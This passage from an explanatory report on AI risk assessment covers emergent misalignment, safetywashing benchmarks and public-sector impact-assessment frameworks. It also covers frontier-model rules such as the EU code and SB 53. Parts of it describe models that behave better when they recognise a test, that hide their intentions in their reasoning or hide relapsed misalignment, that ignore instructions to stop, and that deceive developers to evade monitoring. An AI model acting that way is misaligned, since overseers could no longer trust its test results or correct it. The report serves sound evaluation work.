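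Schreiber and Goldstein found that models usually learned to write insecure code before they became broadly misaligned. In five of the seven training runs that produced misalignment, stopping early could have prevented it, with at least 90% of the task already learned. Stopping early didn't work for reckless medical advice, which made all 12 models misaligned early in training. This is less surprising because several of the test sentences concern people's safety, which reckless medical advice already disregards.

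Other kinds of misbehaviour only sometimes spread together. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training a Llama model on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7% and cut its score on an honesty test from 56.3% to 46.2%. But of the 15 runs in which Schreiber and Goldstein's code training damaged truthfulness or general alignment, only five damaged both, so testing for one would often have missed damage to the other.

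Nobody was harmed in these experiments, and a model that writes about robbing a bank can't carry out the robbery. The results still matter for harm because companies give fine-tuned models access to customers, email and money. An assessor who finds that such a model writes insecure code now has a reason to check its other behavior, especially if the model is large.

A repaired model can pass general tests and still be misaligned. Wang and colleagues found that training on about 200 harmless examples removed the misalignment caused by insecure code, at least on their 44 test questions. But *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes an experiment by Dubiński and colleagues in which further harmless training and two other common remedies hid the misalignment from general tests. It came back when a prompt resembled the original bad examples. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*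 (2026) adds that the remedies did make such relapses less frequent. A company that has repaired a model therefore needs to test it on prompts that resemble the bad examples, as well as on general ones.

### When one improvement may worsen another

Making a model better aligned in one sense can make it worse aligned in another, according to Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*. They distinguish three things that researchers mean by an aligned system:

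- It reliably does the tasks its developers want done.
- It doesn't create or worsen undesirable trends in society, such as discrimination or misinformation.
- It doesn't pursue goals that could lead it to take control from people.

Training a chatbot to invent fewer facts makes it more reliable and reduces the misinformation it spreads. But a model with a more accurate picture of the world may also be better at working out when people are watching it and how to deceive them. Someone who worries mainly about AI taking control might therefore oppose this training unless the developer also added safeguards.

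Another of their examples concerns the reasoning that many models write before they answer. Training a model to keep this reasoning inoffensive makes it look better to users, but the model may learn to hide its intentions rather than change them. A test that searched the reasoning for bad intentions would then give a more dangerous model a better result.

Großmann cites Jha and colleagues as showing that improving one kind of alignment can worsen another. This slightly overstates their support for the claim, since they argue from plausible cases and leave others to measure how often the conflict occurs. They concede that some measures, such as removing harmful material from the training data, serve several kinds of alignment with little downside. They place the burden of argument on anyone who thinks the three kinds are usually compatible, but the claim that they often conflict also needs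 evidence.

Their point still matters to anyone who commissions an "alignment audit". The auditor could spend months checking whether a model can copy itself to other computers when the client wanted to know whether it discriminates against older job applicants.

### Tests that mostly measure capability

An older study of benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models, provides some evidence that these properties do not always go together. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked whether safety benchmarks measure anything besides a model's general ability. They gave each of 26 chat models a single capability score by combining its results on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning. They then calculated how closely the models' ranking by this score matched their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, 0 means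 they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

A higher benchmark score always means a safer model, so a negative correlation between capability and score means that more capable models tended to do worse.

| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising right and wrong in everyday situations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
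| MT-Bench | Giving answers of the kind people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups alike in decisions such as loans | 0.33 |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to get round refusals | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's own opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

Scores on about half of the safety benchmarks mostly tracked capability. A company could therefore train a larger model, score higher on ETHICS and TruthfulQA, and present this as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call "safetywashing". They tentatively distinguish tests of what models know about ethics from tests of how models tend to behave. More capable models were better at recognising right and wrong, but also more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear.

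How a test is scored can matter as much as its subject. A model is well calibrated if, for example, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, also rewards accuracy. Its correlation with accuracy was 0.96, compared with 0.20 for a measure of calibration error alone.

A benchmark that correlates highly with general capability can still help estimate harm. A customer who gets a true answer about her medicine is safer whether the chatbot's truthfulness comes from special training or from general capability. Ren and colleagues mainly object to researchers and companies presenting ordinary progress as safety work. The table also illustrates Jha and colleagues' concern, since the more capable models avoided more misconceptions but also showed more knowledge of biological weapons.

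The alignment benchmarks in this study measured which answers people prefer. They reveal little about whether a model matches a different target, such as a written constitution. The study is more than two years old, and developers have since changed how they train models, so the correlations may no longer hold.

*Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) compared two measures of safety that people often treat as equivalent. It used one automatic judge to decide whether models complied with requests and another to decide whether their answers were harmful. The models complied more often than they gave harmful answers, so some of their answers were safe without being refusals. For example, a chatbot can respond to a question about poisons with the number of an emergency line. During fine-tuning, the smallest model often complied with more requests while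 its answers became less harmful, so judging it by refusals alone would have made it seem to be getting more dangerous.

### Models that recognise a test

Even a well-chosen test can mislead if the model behaves differently during tests. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested rather than used normally. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites evidence that leading models can tell records of tests from records of real use much better than chance. It also cites studies in which models that spontaneously mentioned being tested refused more requests and got higher safety scores.

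Those studies don't show that awareness of being tested causes the refusals, because an obviously dangerous request might both look like a test and provoke a refusal. Experiments provide better evidence. Großmann, Deckenbach and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on texts that describe how evaluations work, and the models then refused harmful requests more often on safety benchmarks. In other experiments, researchers changed the activity inside a model that represents being tested, which changed how readily the model complied with harmful requests.

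The effect on an estimate of harm could be large. Suppose a model refuses 99% of harmful requests when it thinks it is in a test and 90% when it doesn't. If it recognises four tests in five, its measured refusal rate is

$$0.8 \times 0.99 + 0.2 \times 0.90 = 0.972$$

The assessor would expect the system to comply with 2.8% of harmful requests from real users, but it will comply with 10% if it never mistakes real use for a test.

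Assessors can check a model's written reasoning for signs that it has recognised a test, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Training a model not to mention tests might only remove the warning sign. Making the tests look like ordinary use, for example by basing them on real conversations, would help more.

### Three hundred thousand tests without a failure

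A model that behaves the same way in tests and in use may still fail too rarely for the tests to show it. Suppose the pharmacy wants to be 95% confident that its chatbot gives dangerous advice in fewer than 1 in 100,000 conversations. A limit of 1 in 1,000 took about 3,000 tests without an error. By the same calculation, the number needed here, $n$, is

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1 - 0.00001)} \approx 300{,}000$$

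Statisticians call the shortcut for this calculation the rule of three. Showing with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below $p$ takes about $3/p$ tests without a failure. If the chatbot gives dangerous advice once during the tests, the pharmacy needs about 474,000 tests in total. After a substantial update to the model, the pharmacy would have to start again, because the old tests were run on a different chatbot.

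By comparison, Schreiber and Goldstein collected 720 answers from each model, three for each of their 240 sentences. That was enough to compare models, but 720 harmless answers would show only that the failure rate is probably below 1 in 240. That estimate is optimistic, because three answers to the same sentence aren't independent.

A chatbot with a million conversations a day would give dangerous advice to 10 customers a day even if it did so in only 1 in 100,000 conversations. Großmann adds that a single failure can spread, for example if an AI system that has gone wrong copies itself.

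The pharmacy's tests also have to resemble actual use. If the assessors write every question in clear English, 300,000 good answers are weak evidence of how the chatbot will respond to a frightened customer who misspells the name of her medicine. They are even weaker evidence of how it will respond to someone who deliberately looks for the one wording that makes it fail, since he can keep trying until he finds it.

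Assessors need far fewer tests if they know which conversations could lead to serious harm. Suppose that 1 conversation in 1,000 concerns an overdose and that the chatbot can do serious harm only in those. If it gives no dangerous advice in 300 realistic conversations about overdoses, its failure rate in such conversations is probably below 1 in 100, and its overall rate is then below 1 in 100,000. The pharmacy would need a hazard analysis to identify these conversations and records of use to count them. If the analysis missed another danger, such as advice to a pregnant customer, the 300 tests wouldn't reveal it.

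## How impact assessments treat harms, rights and values

Organisations carry out impact assessments partly to identify people like the pregnant customer, whom the pharmacy's 300 tests would have missed. Whether they succeed depends a good deal on where they start. Some frameworks start with harms and rights, and others with values. The frameworks also differ in what assessors examine, whom they consult and what happens after a bad result.

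Suppose a government department pays a winter heating grant to people on low incomes, who usually wait about three weeks for the money. The department wants 90% of applicants to be paid within a week, so it buys software that approves simple applications and sends the rest to an officer. The software meets the target, but it sends almost everyone without a bank statement to the officer, who has an eight-week backlog. Edith, who is 81 and deals only in cash, has no bank statement, so she spends January in a cold flat waiting for her grant. She is worse off than under the old procedure, even though the software is aligned with the department's target.

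### Canada's points system

Canadian federal departments must complete a questionnaire before they automate a decision about someone. The questionnaire, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, contains 65 questions about risk and 41 about what the department is doing to reduce it. The department answers them when it starts designing the system and again before launch, then publishes the final result.

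The duty comes from the Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* states that the directive applies to software that makes or supports decisions that could affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. Assessors therefore examine the use of a system in a particular decision, not a model on its own. The directive binds departments, not private companies. Chambers' *Doing Business In* (2026) notes that Canada still has no general AI law. AI was deliberately left out of a June 2026 privacy bill, though the bill includes some duties on automated decisions.

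The risk questions cover six areas. The scores for the heating grant are invented.

| Area | Maximum | Heating grant |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 22 | 12 |
| System | 17 | 8 |
| Algorithm | 15 | 8 |
| Decision | 8 | 4 |
| Impact | 52 | 29 |
| Data | 55 | 32 |
| Total | 169 | 93 |

The department scores 93 out of 169, or 55%, which puts the heating grant in Level III (high impact). Level I (little or no impact) covers scores up to 25%, Level II (moderate) up to 50%, Level III up to 75% and Level IV (very high) anything above that.

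A department can earn a deduction by reducing the risk. The questions about mitigation are worth up to 77 points, and a department with at least 80% of these, which means 62 points, takes 15% off its risk score. Suppose the department has 61 points. It gets no deduction, and the system stays in Level III. With one more point, perhaps for keeping better records of each decision, the score becomes

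$$93 \times 0.85 = 79.05$$

or 47% of the maximum, and the system drops to Level II.

The level determines, among other things, how much peer review and human involvement the directive requires. At Level III a person has to make the final decision, while at Level II the software can decide alone. One point for better records could therefore allow the department to use the software to refuse people without an officer's involvement.

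Adding up points can also hide a severe harm. The questions about the decision and its impact are worth 60 points together. A department that gave the worst answer to all of them and scored nothing elsewhere would get 36%, and its system would count as moderate. A system that dangerous would probably score in other areas too, for example for using personal information. Still, it is odd that the questions about data carry more points than the questions about what happens to people.

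Another rule requires officials who don't know the answer to a question to choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for questions about mitigation, because the department gets no credit for a safeguard it isn't sure about. But for questions about risk, it can make the score too low. Officials who have never asked how long the effects of a delay last would get the same score as officials who know that the effects are brief. They can correct this in the second round of answers, just before launch.

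Departments have to consult their lawyers, and the Secretariat tells them to involve privacy and diversity specialists. They can also get points for consulting applicants or groups that represent them, but all the questions about consultation are worth only 10 of the 77 points. A department could therefore get the deduction without ever speaking to someone like Edith, since full marks for everything else would give it 67 points, or 87%.

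A high level adds requirements but doesn't by itself stop a project. Meeting those requirements doesn't lower the level. To change it, the department has to complete a new assessment with updated information.

### Two assessments under the EU AI Act

The AI Act divides assessment between the developer of a system, which it calls the provider, and the deployer. Article 9 applies to providers of high-risk systems, such as software that decides who gets public benefits. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's version of the Act with the 2026 changes marked, lists the steps Article 9 requires. The provider identifies known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. It estimates the risks of the intended use and of foreseeable misuse, and adds any found after launch. It then reduces the risks until the remaining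 risk, from each hazard and overall, is acceptable.

Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through the system's design or by giving deployers adequate technical information. Edith's wait is long partly because the software treats a missing bank statement as a reason for delay, which the provider could change. But the department also has too few officers, and the provider cannot fix that. The provider could meet Article 9 by making the software accept other documents and warning the department that difficult cases need prompt attention, even if the department ignored the warning.

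Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires some deployers of high-risk AI systems to assess the effect on fundamental rights before first using them. It applies to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and organisations that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. A supermarket chain that uses high-risk software to choose between job applicants doesn't have to do this assessment.

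The deployer has to cover six points. For the heating grant, its answers might be:

| What the deployer describes | Possible answer |
|---|---|
| The process in which it will use the system | Sorting grant applications |
| How long and how often it will use it | Every working day from October to March |
| The people and groups it is likely to affect | Applicants and their households, including people without bank accounts |
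| Specific risks of harm to them | People who deal in cash wait eight weeks without heating |
| Human oversight | An officer checks every application that the software doesn't approve |
| What it will do if the harm occurs | Emergency payment within two days, and a telephone line for complaints |

The answers depend on one another. If a department wrote only "applicants" in the third row, it might never think of people without bank accounts, and the fourth row would then list only risks that all applicants share.

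The department sends the results of the finished assessment to the market surveillance authority, the public body that enforces the Act. Article 27 sets no pass mark and doesn't require the department to wait for approval. The department could describe the eight-week delay, promise emergency payments and go ahead. But it would still have other duties, including those under Article 26, which requires a deployer to suspend use of a system and inform the authority if it has reason to think the system may present a risk even when people follow its instructions.

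Neither Article 9 nor Article 27 requires anyone to consult the people affected. CECU's *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (2025) calls for active participation and criticises the article's limited scope and minimal procedural safeguards. CECU is a Spanish consumer federation, so it has an interest in a stronger role for the public. But its criticism fits the example, since the department could most easily learn about cash payments by talking to some pensioners.

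### What changed in Europe in 2026

The EU amended the timetable and Article 27 in July 2026. The postponed rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses such as benefits, credit and recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices, according to the final text from the Council of the European Union (2026). Legal 500 points out that these dates don't depend on whether the standards are ready, so companies shouldn't count on another delay.

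A system already in use on the starting date generally falls under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities are covered even without such a change, but their providers and deployers have until 2 August 2030 to comply. If the department launches its software in November 2027, Edith may have to wait almost three years for the protections of Article 27, whereas waiting another month would require the department to do the assessment before launching.

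Before the amendment, the text said that the rights assessment should complement the data protection impact assessment, which European law already requires for risky uses of personal data. Under the new text, a deployer that has already met a duty of the rights assessment in its data protection assessment can refer to the relevant part or copy it.

EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by a network of digital rights groups and eight other organisations, accepts that this could avoid duplication but warns that deployers might claim that the data protection assessment covers everything. It adds that most organisations concentrate on data security in those assessments, and that some harms come from the design of a system or from automation itself. In the case of the heating grant, someone assessing data protection would check how the department stores people's bank statements, but could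 easily overlook a woman who doesn't have any.

In a notice of 16 November 2026, *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, the European Commission invited anyone to comment on a draft questionnaire by 15 January 2027. It is also looking for deployers to try the draft on their own systems. The questionnaire follows the six points of Article 27, and the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights contributed to it. Deployers will have to use the final version, which may help to settle how much they can leave out.

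A related method for researchers with EU funding avoids one problem with the Canadian scores. Rijo (2026) reports in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* that researchers rate likelihood and severity on four levels for each right separately, without using numbers or averaging across rights. Suppose the heating software has a severe effect on the right to social assistance and hardly any on privacy, free expression and freedom of religion. An average over the four would look reassuring, but respecting the other three rights wouldn't keep people warm. However, separate ratings don't show which of two systems is worse overall, so officials with time to fix only one would have to weigh the rights against each other themselves.

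### Harm to democracy and the rule of law

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 countries and is separate from the EU. In November 2024 its Committee on Artificial Intelligence adopted HUDERIA, a method for assessing how AI systems affect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. HUDERIA therefore covers more than the effects on people a system affects directly. It is guidance, and governments can use other methods to meet their duties under the Council's treaty on AI.

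HUDERIA has four parts. Assessors first analyse the context, including what the system is for, how its developers built it and where people will use it. They use this analysis to decide whether a fuller assessment is worthwhile and whether the project should go ahead. They involve people whom the system may affect, and put more effort into this where the risks are greater. They then assess each possible impact and draw up a plan to deal with it. They revisit the assessment when the system or its surroundings change.

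Assessors judge an impact by how serious it is, how many people it affects, whether it can be reversed and how likely it is. For the heating grant, they might find that the delay affects 300 people, and that a late payment restores the money but doesn't undo a month of cold or a case of pneumonia. The plan should avoid the harm if possible, and otherwise reduce it, repair it or compensate for it, in that order. Accepting other documents therefore comes before paying compensation.

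Suppose the software refuses some applications and the department can't explain why. Even applicants who should have been refused would then find it hard to appeal. They may not be worse off in money or health, so a safety engineer might find no harm. Because HUDERIA includes the rule of law, the department would still have to consider whether people can challenge its decisions.

Impact assessments cover such a wide range of effects that some are very hard to estimate. Assessors can count people without heating, for example, but they have no obvious way to measure how much one department's software weakens democracy.

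### "Valid and reliable" is not "safe"

The American National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distinguishes unusually clearly between doing a job and avoiding harm. Its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, lists "valid and reliable" and "safe" as separate characteristics of trustworthy AI. A system is valid if objective evidence shows that it meets the requirements for a specific use. It is safe if, under defined conditions, it doesn't endanger life, health, property or the environment. The heating software is valid for the department's target because 90% of applicants have their money within a week, but whether it is safe depends partly on what happens to the other 10%.

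NIST also treats validity and reliability as the basis for the other characteristics. This is reasonable because if the software's decisions were random, the department couldn't predict who would suffer, and a safeguard for people without bank accounts might protect the wrong people.

The heading "safe" doesn't cover every harm. NIST lists privacy, security and fairness separately, so discrimination against older applicants would appear under fairness.

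Organisations that use NIST's AI Risk Management Framework first set up responsibilities and policies, then describe the system's context and possible effects, measure the risks and manage them. NIST encourages them to consult outsiders, including affected communities. Each organisation decides how much risk to tolerate, but NIST recommends stopping development or use if the negative risk is unacceptable. The framework is voluntary, so nobody enforces its recommendations.

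What counts as a harm can also depend on politics. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan recommended that NIST remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework. Fewer assessors may look for the related harms if these references are removed, even though the harms would be no less common.

In 2025, ISO and IEC published a more specific standard for impact assessments, ISO/IEC 42005. It guides organisations through assessing how an AI system and its foreseeable uses may affect individuals, groups and society. It therefore complements ISO/IEC 23894, in which risk means a possible effect on objectives that the organisation chooses for itself. Under ISO/IEC 42005, Edith's cold flat is relevant even if none of the department's objectives mention her.

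Assessors describe the system, its data, its intended uses and the setting in which people will use it. They identify who it may affect and record possible benefits and harms, including harms from failures and foreseeable misuse. For the heating grant, they would record the faster payments to most applicants and the slower payments to Edith. Organisations can set thresholds in advance for uses that need special scrutiny, but they choose where to set them and what to do when a system crosses them. Listing benefits beside harms gives a fuller picture, but it can also tempt assessors to weigh the gains for the 90% against the losses for the 10%, as happened with the recovery rate and the patients who died of an allergy.

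### From a value to a requirement

*Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026), which advises researchers with EU funding, starts from values. It distinguishes whether an AI system fits the ethical values of the groups that will use it from whether it respects individuals' rights. For example, a companion robot in a school may convey values to children that their parents don't share, which also raises questions about freedom of thought and religion. Although values can differ even between neighbouring villages, a local majority can't take away a child's rights.

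UNESCO, the United Nations organisation for education, science and culture, published its Ethical Impact Assessment in 2023, mainly for public bodies that buy AI. It is based on a recommendation about AI ethics that UNESCO's member states adopted in 2021. Officials first describe the project and ask whether they need AI at all. In the heating example, they might find that most of the delay comes from asking for bank statements that another department already has. They also plan how to involve the people affected.

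Officials then work through principles such as safety, fairness, privacy, sustainability and human oversight. For each one, they ask whether the right procedures are in place and what good or bad effects the system could have. The assessment therefore starts with values but soon becomes a search for harms. The principle of fairness helps Edith only when someone asks who might wait longer than others.

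The standard IEEE 7000, published in 2021 by an international association of engineers, goes further in the other direction and turns values into instructions for designers. It doesn't say which values a system should serve. For the heating grant, the process could run like this:

1. The team describes how the department will use the software and whom it will affect.
2. It talks to some of these people and asks what they value. It considers the likely consequences of the system, the duties that people have to one another, and the effect on people's character. Several pensioners say that they hate having to plead for money, and the team records "dignity".
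3. The team and the department's managers rank the values. They put dignity above speed, but below preventing fraud.
4. The team works out what dignity requires here. People without bank accounts should be able to apply without explaining their private lives to a stranger.
5. It converts this into requirements that someone can check. The software must accept a pension letter instead of a bank statement, and the median wait for people who use one must be no more than two days longer than for everyone else.
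6. The team asks what could prevent the system from meeting these requirements. It finds that the software can't read faded letters, estimates how often this will happen, and has staff type in the details by hand.
7. It tests the finished system against the requirements and keeps a record that links each one to the value behind it.

The team can identify harms at the second step, when people describe what they fear, and at the sixth, when engineers look for risks. But the sixth step mainly covers threats to existing requirements. For example, some applicants whose money is late might heat their rooms with camping stoves and risk carbon monoxide poisoning. If nobody mentioned stoves, and the team set no requirement about health, it could complete all seven steps without noticing the danger. Engineers doing a hazard analysis would be more likely to ask what people do when they are cold, but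 they would probably not discover that the old form humiliated people.

In Khlaaf's terms, the rule about pension letters is a system requirement, because it comes from what stakeholders want. A rule that the department must phone every applicant who has waited a week in freezing weather could be a safety requirement, because it comes from analysing how a delay might kill someone. The department needs both kinds of requirement, and a polite phone call could also serve the applicant's dignity.

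A team can follow IEEE 7000 carefully and still choose the wrong values. The managers put preventing fraud above dignity, and Edith might not agree. But the process does record their decision, so she can see what she disagrees with if the department publishes the record.

### Whether anyone checks alignment

None of these frameworks provides a general test of value alignment, but several include checks that a system matches a stated target. IEEE 7000 comes closest, because it turns people's values into requirements and has someone test the system against those requirements. NIST's notion of a "valid" system and Article 9's requirement that a system perform consistently for its intended purpose are narrower, because the target is a purpose, which needn't reflect anyone's deeper values. The Canadian questionnaire covers a department's reasons for automation and its performance targets, but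 the score is meant to show impact, not how well the system will meet those targets.

These checks apply to a system in a particular use. They would show the department whether its software pays people on time, but not whether a language model inside it tends to flatter officers or conceal mistakes. This may not matter much for software that only sorts applications. It would matter more if the department replaced the software with an AI agent that could change payment records. An agent told to clear the backlog might mark Edith's application as withdrawn.

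Assessors could treat this tendency as a hazard. Article 9 covers any known or reasonably foreseeable risk to health, safety or rights, and does not exclude risks from a system's aims. But assessors would need tests of the model's behaviour, which the department may not be able to run. The developers of the underlying models, who are subject to separate rules, are better placed to run them.

### Do finished assessments change anything?

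A department can complete any of these forms without changing what it does. Critics often fear that assessments will become paperwork, and the length of the documents adds to that concern. The Canadian tool now has 106 questions, up from 85 in an earlier version that the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat still has online. DPD en xarxa's *DPIA-FRIA Model Template*, which combines the European assessments of data protection and fundamental rights, is 64 pages long when blank. An official with a short deadline may look for acceptable answers rather than true ones.

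The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a system that helps officers sort claims gives a risk score of 30 and a mitigation score of 29, under an older set of questions. The low score put the system in Level I, for which the directive required no peer review and no notice to the people affected. That may have been reasonable, since officers recalculate a claim if the client asks about it. But people who don't know that software has affected their claim are less likely to ask, which makes it harder to find out if the score was too low.

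The form is at least public, so outsiders can read the department's answers and object to them. Canada has also strengthened the process. The Secretariat's *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* required departments to publish an assessment before launching a system, and extended the directive to internal uses such as hiring. Its *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) added that officials must approve the results, as well as complete and publish them. The World Privacy Forum (2024) reports that the team in charge of the questionnaire calls it a work in progress.

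By contrast, Article 27 requires deployers to notify an authority of their results, but doesn't require them to publish the assessment. Edith would have to rely on the authority, which may receive thousands of forms, to notice that one of them didn't mention people without bank accounts.

Assessments can have more effect when a regulator examines them before launch. A&O Shearman's *Irish Supervisory Authority DPC Publishes AI Insights Report* (2026) summarises what Ireland's Data Protection Commission learned from supervising about 180 AI products and services. The regulator expects companies to contact it at least eight weeks before a launch and to provide assessments that contain detailed analysis and record design decisions. If a company offers only general claims of compliance without evidence, the regulator may ask it to pause the launch. The regulator doesn't approve products, and its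 recommendations aren't binding, but it can use its other powers if a company ignores a critical problem.

This is a good but limited reply to the claim that assessments are bound to be mere paperwork. These assessments concern data protection, and the companies include some of the largest in the world, which can afford specialists. A small town's housing office may have neither a specialist nor a regulator who will read its form closely. The summary also doesn't report how many launches changed or how many people avoided harm.

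Better guidance might help such offices. *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)*, by the non-profit law centre ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights, takes public authorities through the process in five phases. The Commission's questionnaire will also be available as an online tool. Simple forms make busy officials more likely to finish the assessment, but can also make it easier to finish without thinking. The Commission's trials with real deployers could show which happens more often, especially if it checks whether the deployers found a risk they hadn't known about.

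Readers of a completed assessment can apply a similar check by asking what the organisation changed because of it. If the department now accepts pension letters, the assessment did some good, whatever its score. If the assessment described Edith's problem correctly but led to no change, it hasn't helped her stay warm.

| Framework | What assessors examine | What they judge it against | Whom they consult | After a bad result |
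|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment | A federal system that makes or supports a decision | Effects on rights, health, economic interests and ecosystems, plus risks in the project and data | Lawyers; specialists and affected people to varying degrees | More requirements, such as human decisions |
| AI Act, Article 9 | A high-risk system in its intended use and foreseeable misuse | Risks to health, safety and fundamental rights | No duty to consult affected people | The provider has to reduce the risk until it is acceptable |
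| AI Act, Article 27 | A deployer's use of a high-risk system | Risks of harm to people's fundamental rights | No duty to consult affected people | The deployer plans its response and notifies the authority |
| HUDERIA | A system in its context | Human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Affected people, in proportion to the risk | Avoid, reduce, repair or compensate; possibly abandon the project |
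| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | A system in its context | Several characteristics, including validity, safety and fairness | Outside experts and affected communities | Voluntary: reduce the risk or stop |
| ISO/IEC 42005 | A system and its foreseeable uses | Benefits and harms to individuals, groups and society | People with an interest in the system | The organisation decides |
| UNESCO's Ethical Impact Assessment | A system that a public body plans to buy or use | UNESCO's ethical principles | Affected people and other groups | The public body decides |
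| IEEE 7000 | A system during design | Values that the team and stakeholders identify | Stakeholders, when identifying values | Engineers change the design or treat the risk |

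## How frontier AI frameworks treat misalignment

The department that pays Edith's heating grant can't easily find out whether a language model inside its software tends to conceal mistakes, but the company that trained the model can. Companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, assess them under separate rules. These rules address the harm a model might do and treat misalignment as one possible cause.

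### Where the European code puts misalignment

The European Commission released a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI on 10 July 2025, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Independent experts led the drafting of the code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which developers can follow to meet the duties that the EU's AI Act sets for models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The experts assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have these duties.

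Risk here means the probability and severity of harm, as elsewhere in the Act. Developers who sign the code must always assess four risks:

| Systemic risk | What could happen |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) | The model makes an attack or accident with such materials easier or worse |
| Loss of control | People can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model |
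| Cyber offence | The model makes large, sophisticated cyberattacks easier or worse |
| Harmful manipulation | The model helps to distort the beliefs or behaviour of many people, or of a few powerful ones |

They also have to look for other systemic risks, such as major accidents, discrimination or damage to public mental health.

Misalignment appears in a separate list of sources of risk, not among the four. The list covers a model's capabilities, its propensities, and circumstances such as its access to tools and number of users. The propensities include misalignment with human intent, misalignment with human values, discriminatory bias, a tendency to make things up, and "lawlessness", which means acting without reasonable regard for legal duties or for the legally protected interests of others.

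Listing intent, values and lawlessness as separate entries is useful. When the assistant Adam threatened a restaurant manager to get Peter a table, and Peter approved, Adam was aligned with Peter's intent. A developer who checked only for misalignment with intent would miss the lawlessness that the full list would reveal.

Of the four descriptions, only the one for loss of control mentions misalignment. The other risks can arise without it, since a model that explains to a terrorist how to grow a pathogen may be doing what he asked. But misalignment can contribute to those risks too. For example, nobody had asked the agents that broke into Hugging Face to carry out a cyberattack.

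If a developer finds that its model sometimes ignores an instruction to stop, the code requires the developer to describe how this could lead to serious harm. For example, the developer might use the model to help train its successor, and the model might continue after a researcher tells it to stop, leaving a dangerous fault in the new model. The developer then tests how often the model ignores such instructions and whether it could hide doing so, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. The estimate can be a range of percentages or just "unlikely" and "high impact".

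The developer adds a safety margin in case its tests missed something, then decides whether the risk is acceptable. If it isn't, the developer has to restrict or withhold the model, reduce the risk and assess it again. As with the draft standard for high-risk systems, the developer chooses the criteria for acceptable risk, though it has to justify them to the EU's AI Office.

For the four main risks, these criteria must include tiers, at least one of which the model hasn't reached. The developer must define the tiers by capability and may also use propensities, so it could define a tier for loss of control entirely by how long a model can work without supervision. If the next version were equally capable but ignored twice as many instructions to stop, it would stay in the same tier. The developer would still have to consider the change when judging whether the risk was acceptable, and a large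 enough change would require it to review its whole framework.

The code also requires developers to give the AI Office a specification of how they intend the model to behave. It must include the model's principles, how the model should rank them when they conflict, and the topics on which it should refuse instructions. GovAI's *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* notes that developers increasingly write such documents anyway. If a model refuses to discuss a medicine, an official can use the specification to check whether the developer intended the refusal. The specification records what the developer chose, so it can't show that the choice was a good one.

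Outside evaluators are supposed to get both the most capable version of a model on the market and the version with the fewest safeguards. They need both because the version with the fewest safeguards shows what someone could do after breaking through the safeguards, but it may behave quite differently from the version customers use, so it's a poor guide to that version's propensities.

The glossary defines "insider threats" to include AI models as well as disgruntled employees and industrial spies, so developers also have to protect a model from theft by the model itself.

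### Fifty people or a billion dollars

The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025), a law on frontier AI, defines the relevant harm much more narrowly. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the European threshold. It defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will contribute to death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

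The incident must also involve a model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human supervision; or evading the control of its developer or user. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists the scale of harm and these three routes as four alternatives, which makes the definition look broader than it is. Under the statute, a model that escapes from a test computer and does nothing else has evaded control, but the escape is a catastrophic risk only if it could foreseeably lead to harm on that scale.

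Misalignment therefore matters mainly through the second and third routes, and only when the possible harm is enormous. The sycophantic version of GPT-4o would probably not qualify even if it had made thousands of people's lives worse, because they would have suffered separately over weeks rather than in one incident. Under the European code, a developer could treat the same behaviour as a risk to public mental health.

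SB 53 requires developers to report one kind of misbehaviour even if no one has been hurt, which is when a model deceives them to get around their controls or monitoring. They have to report it only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

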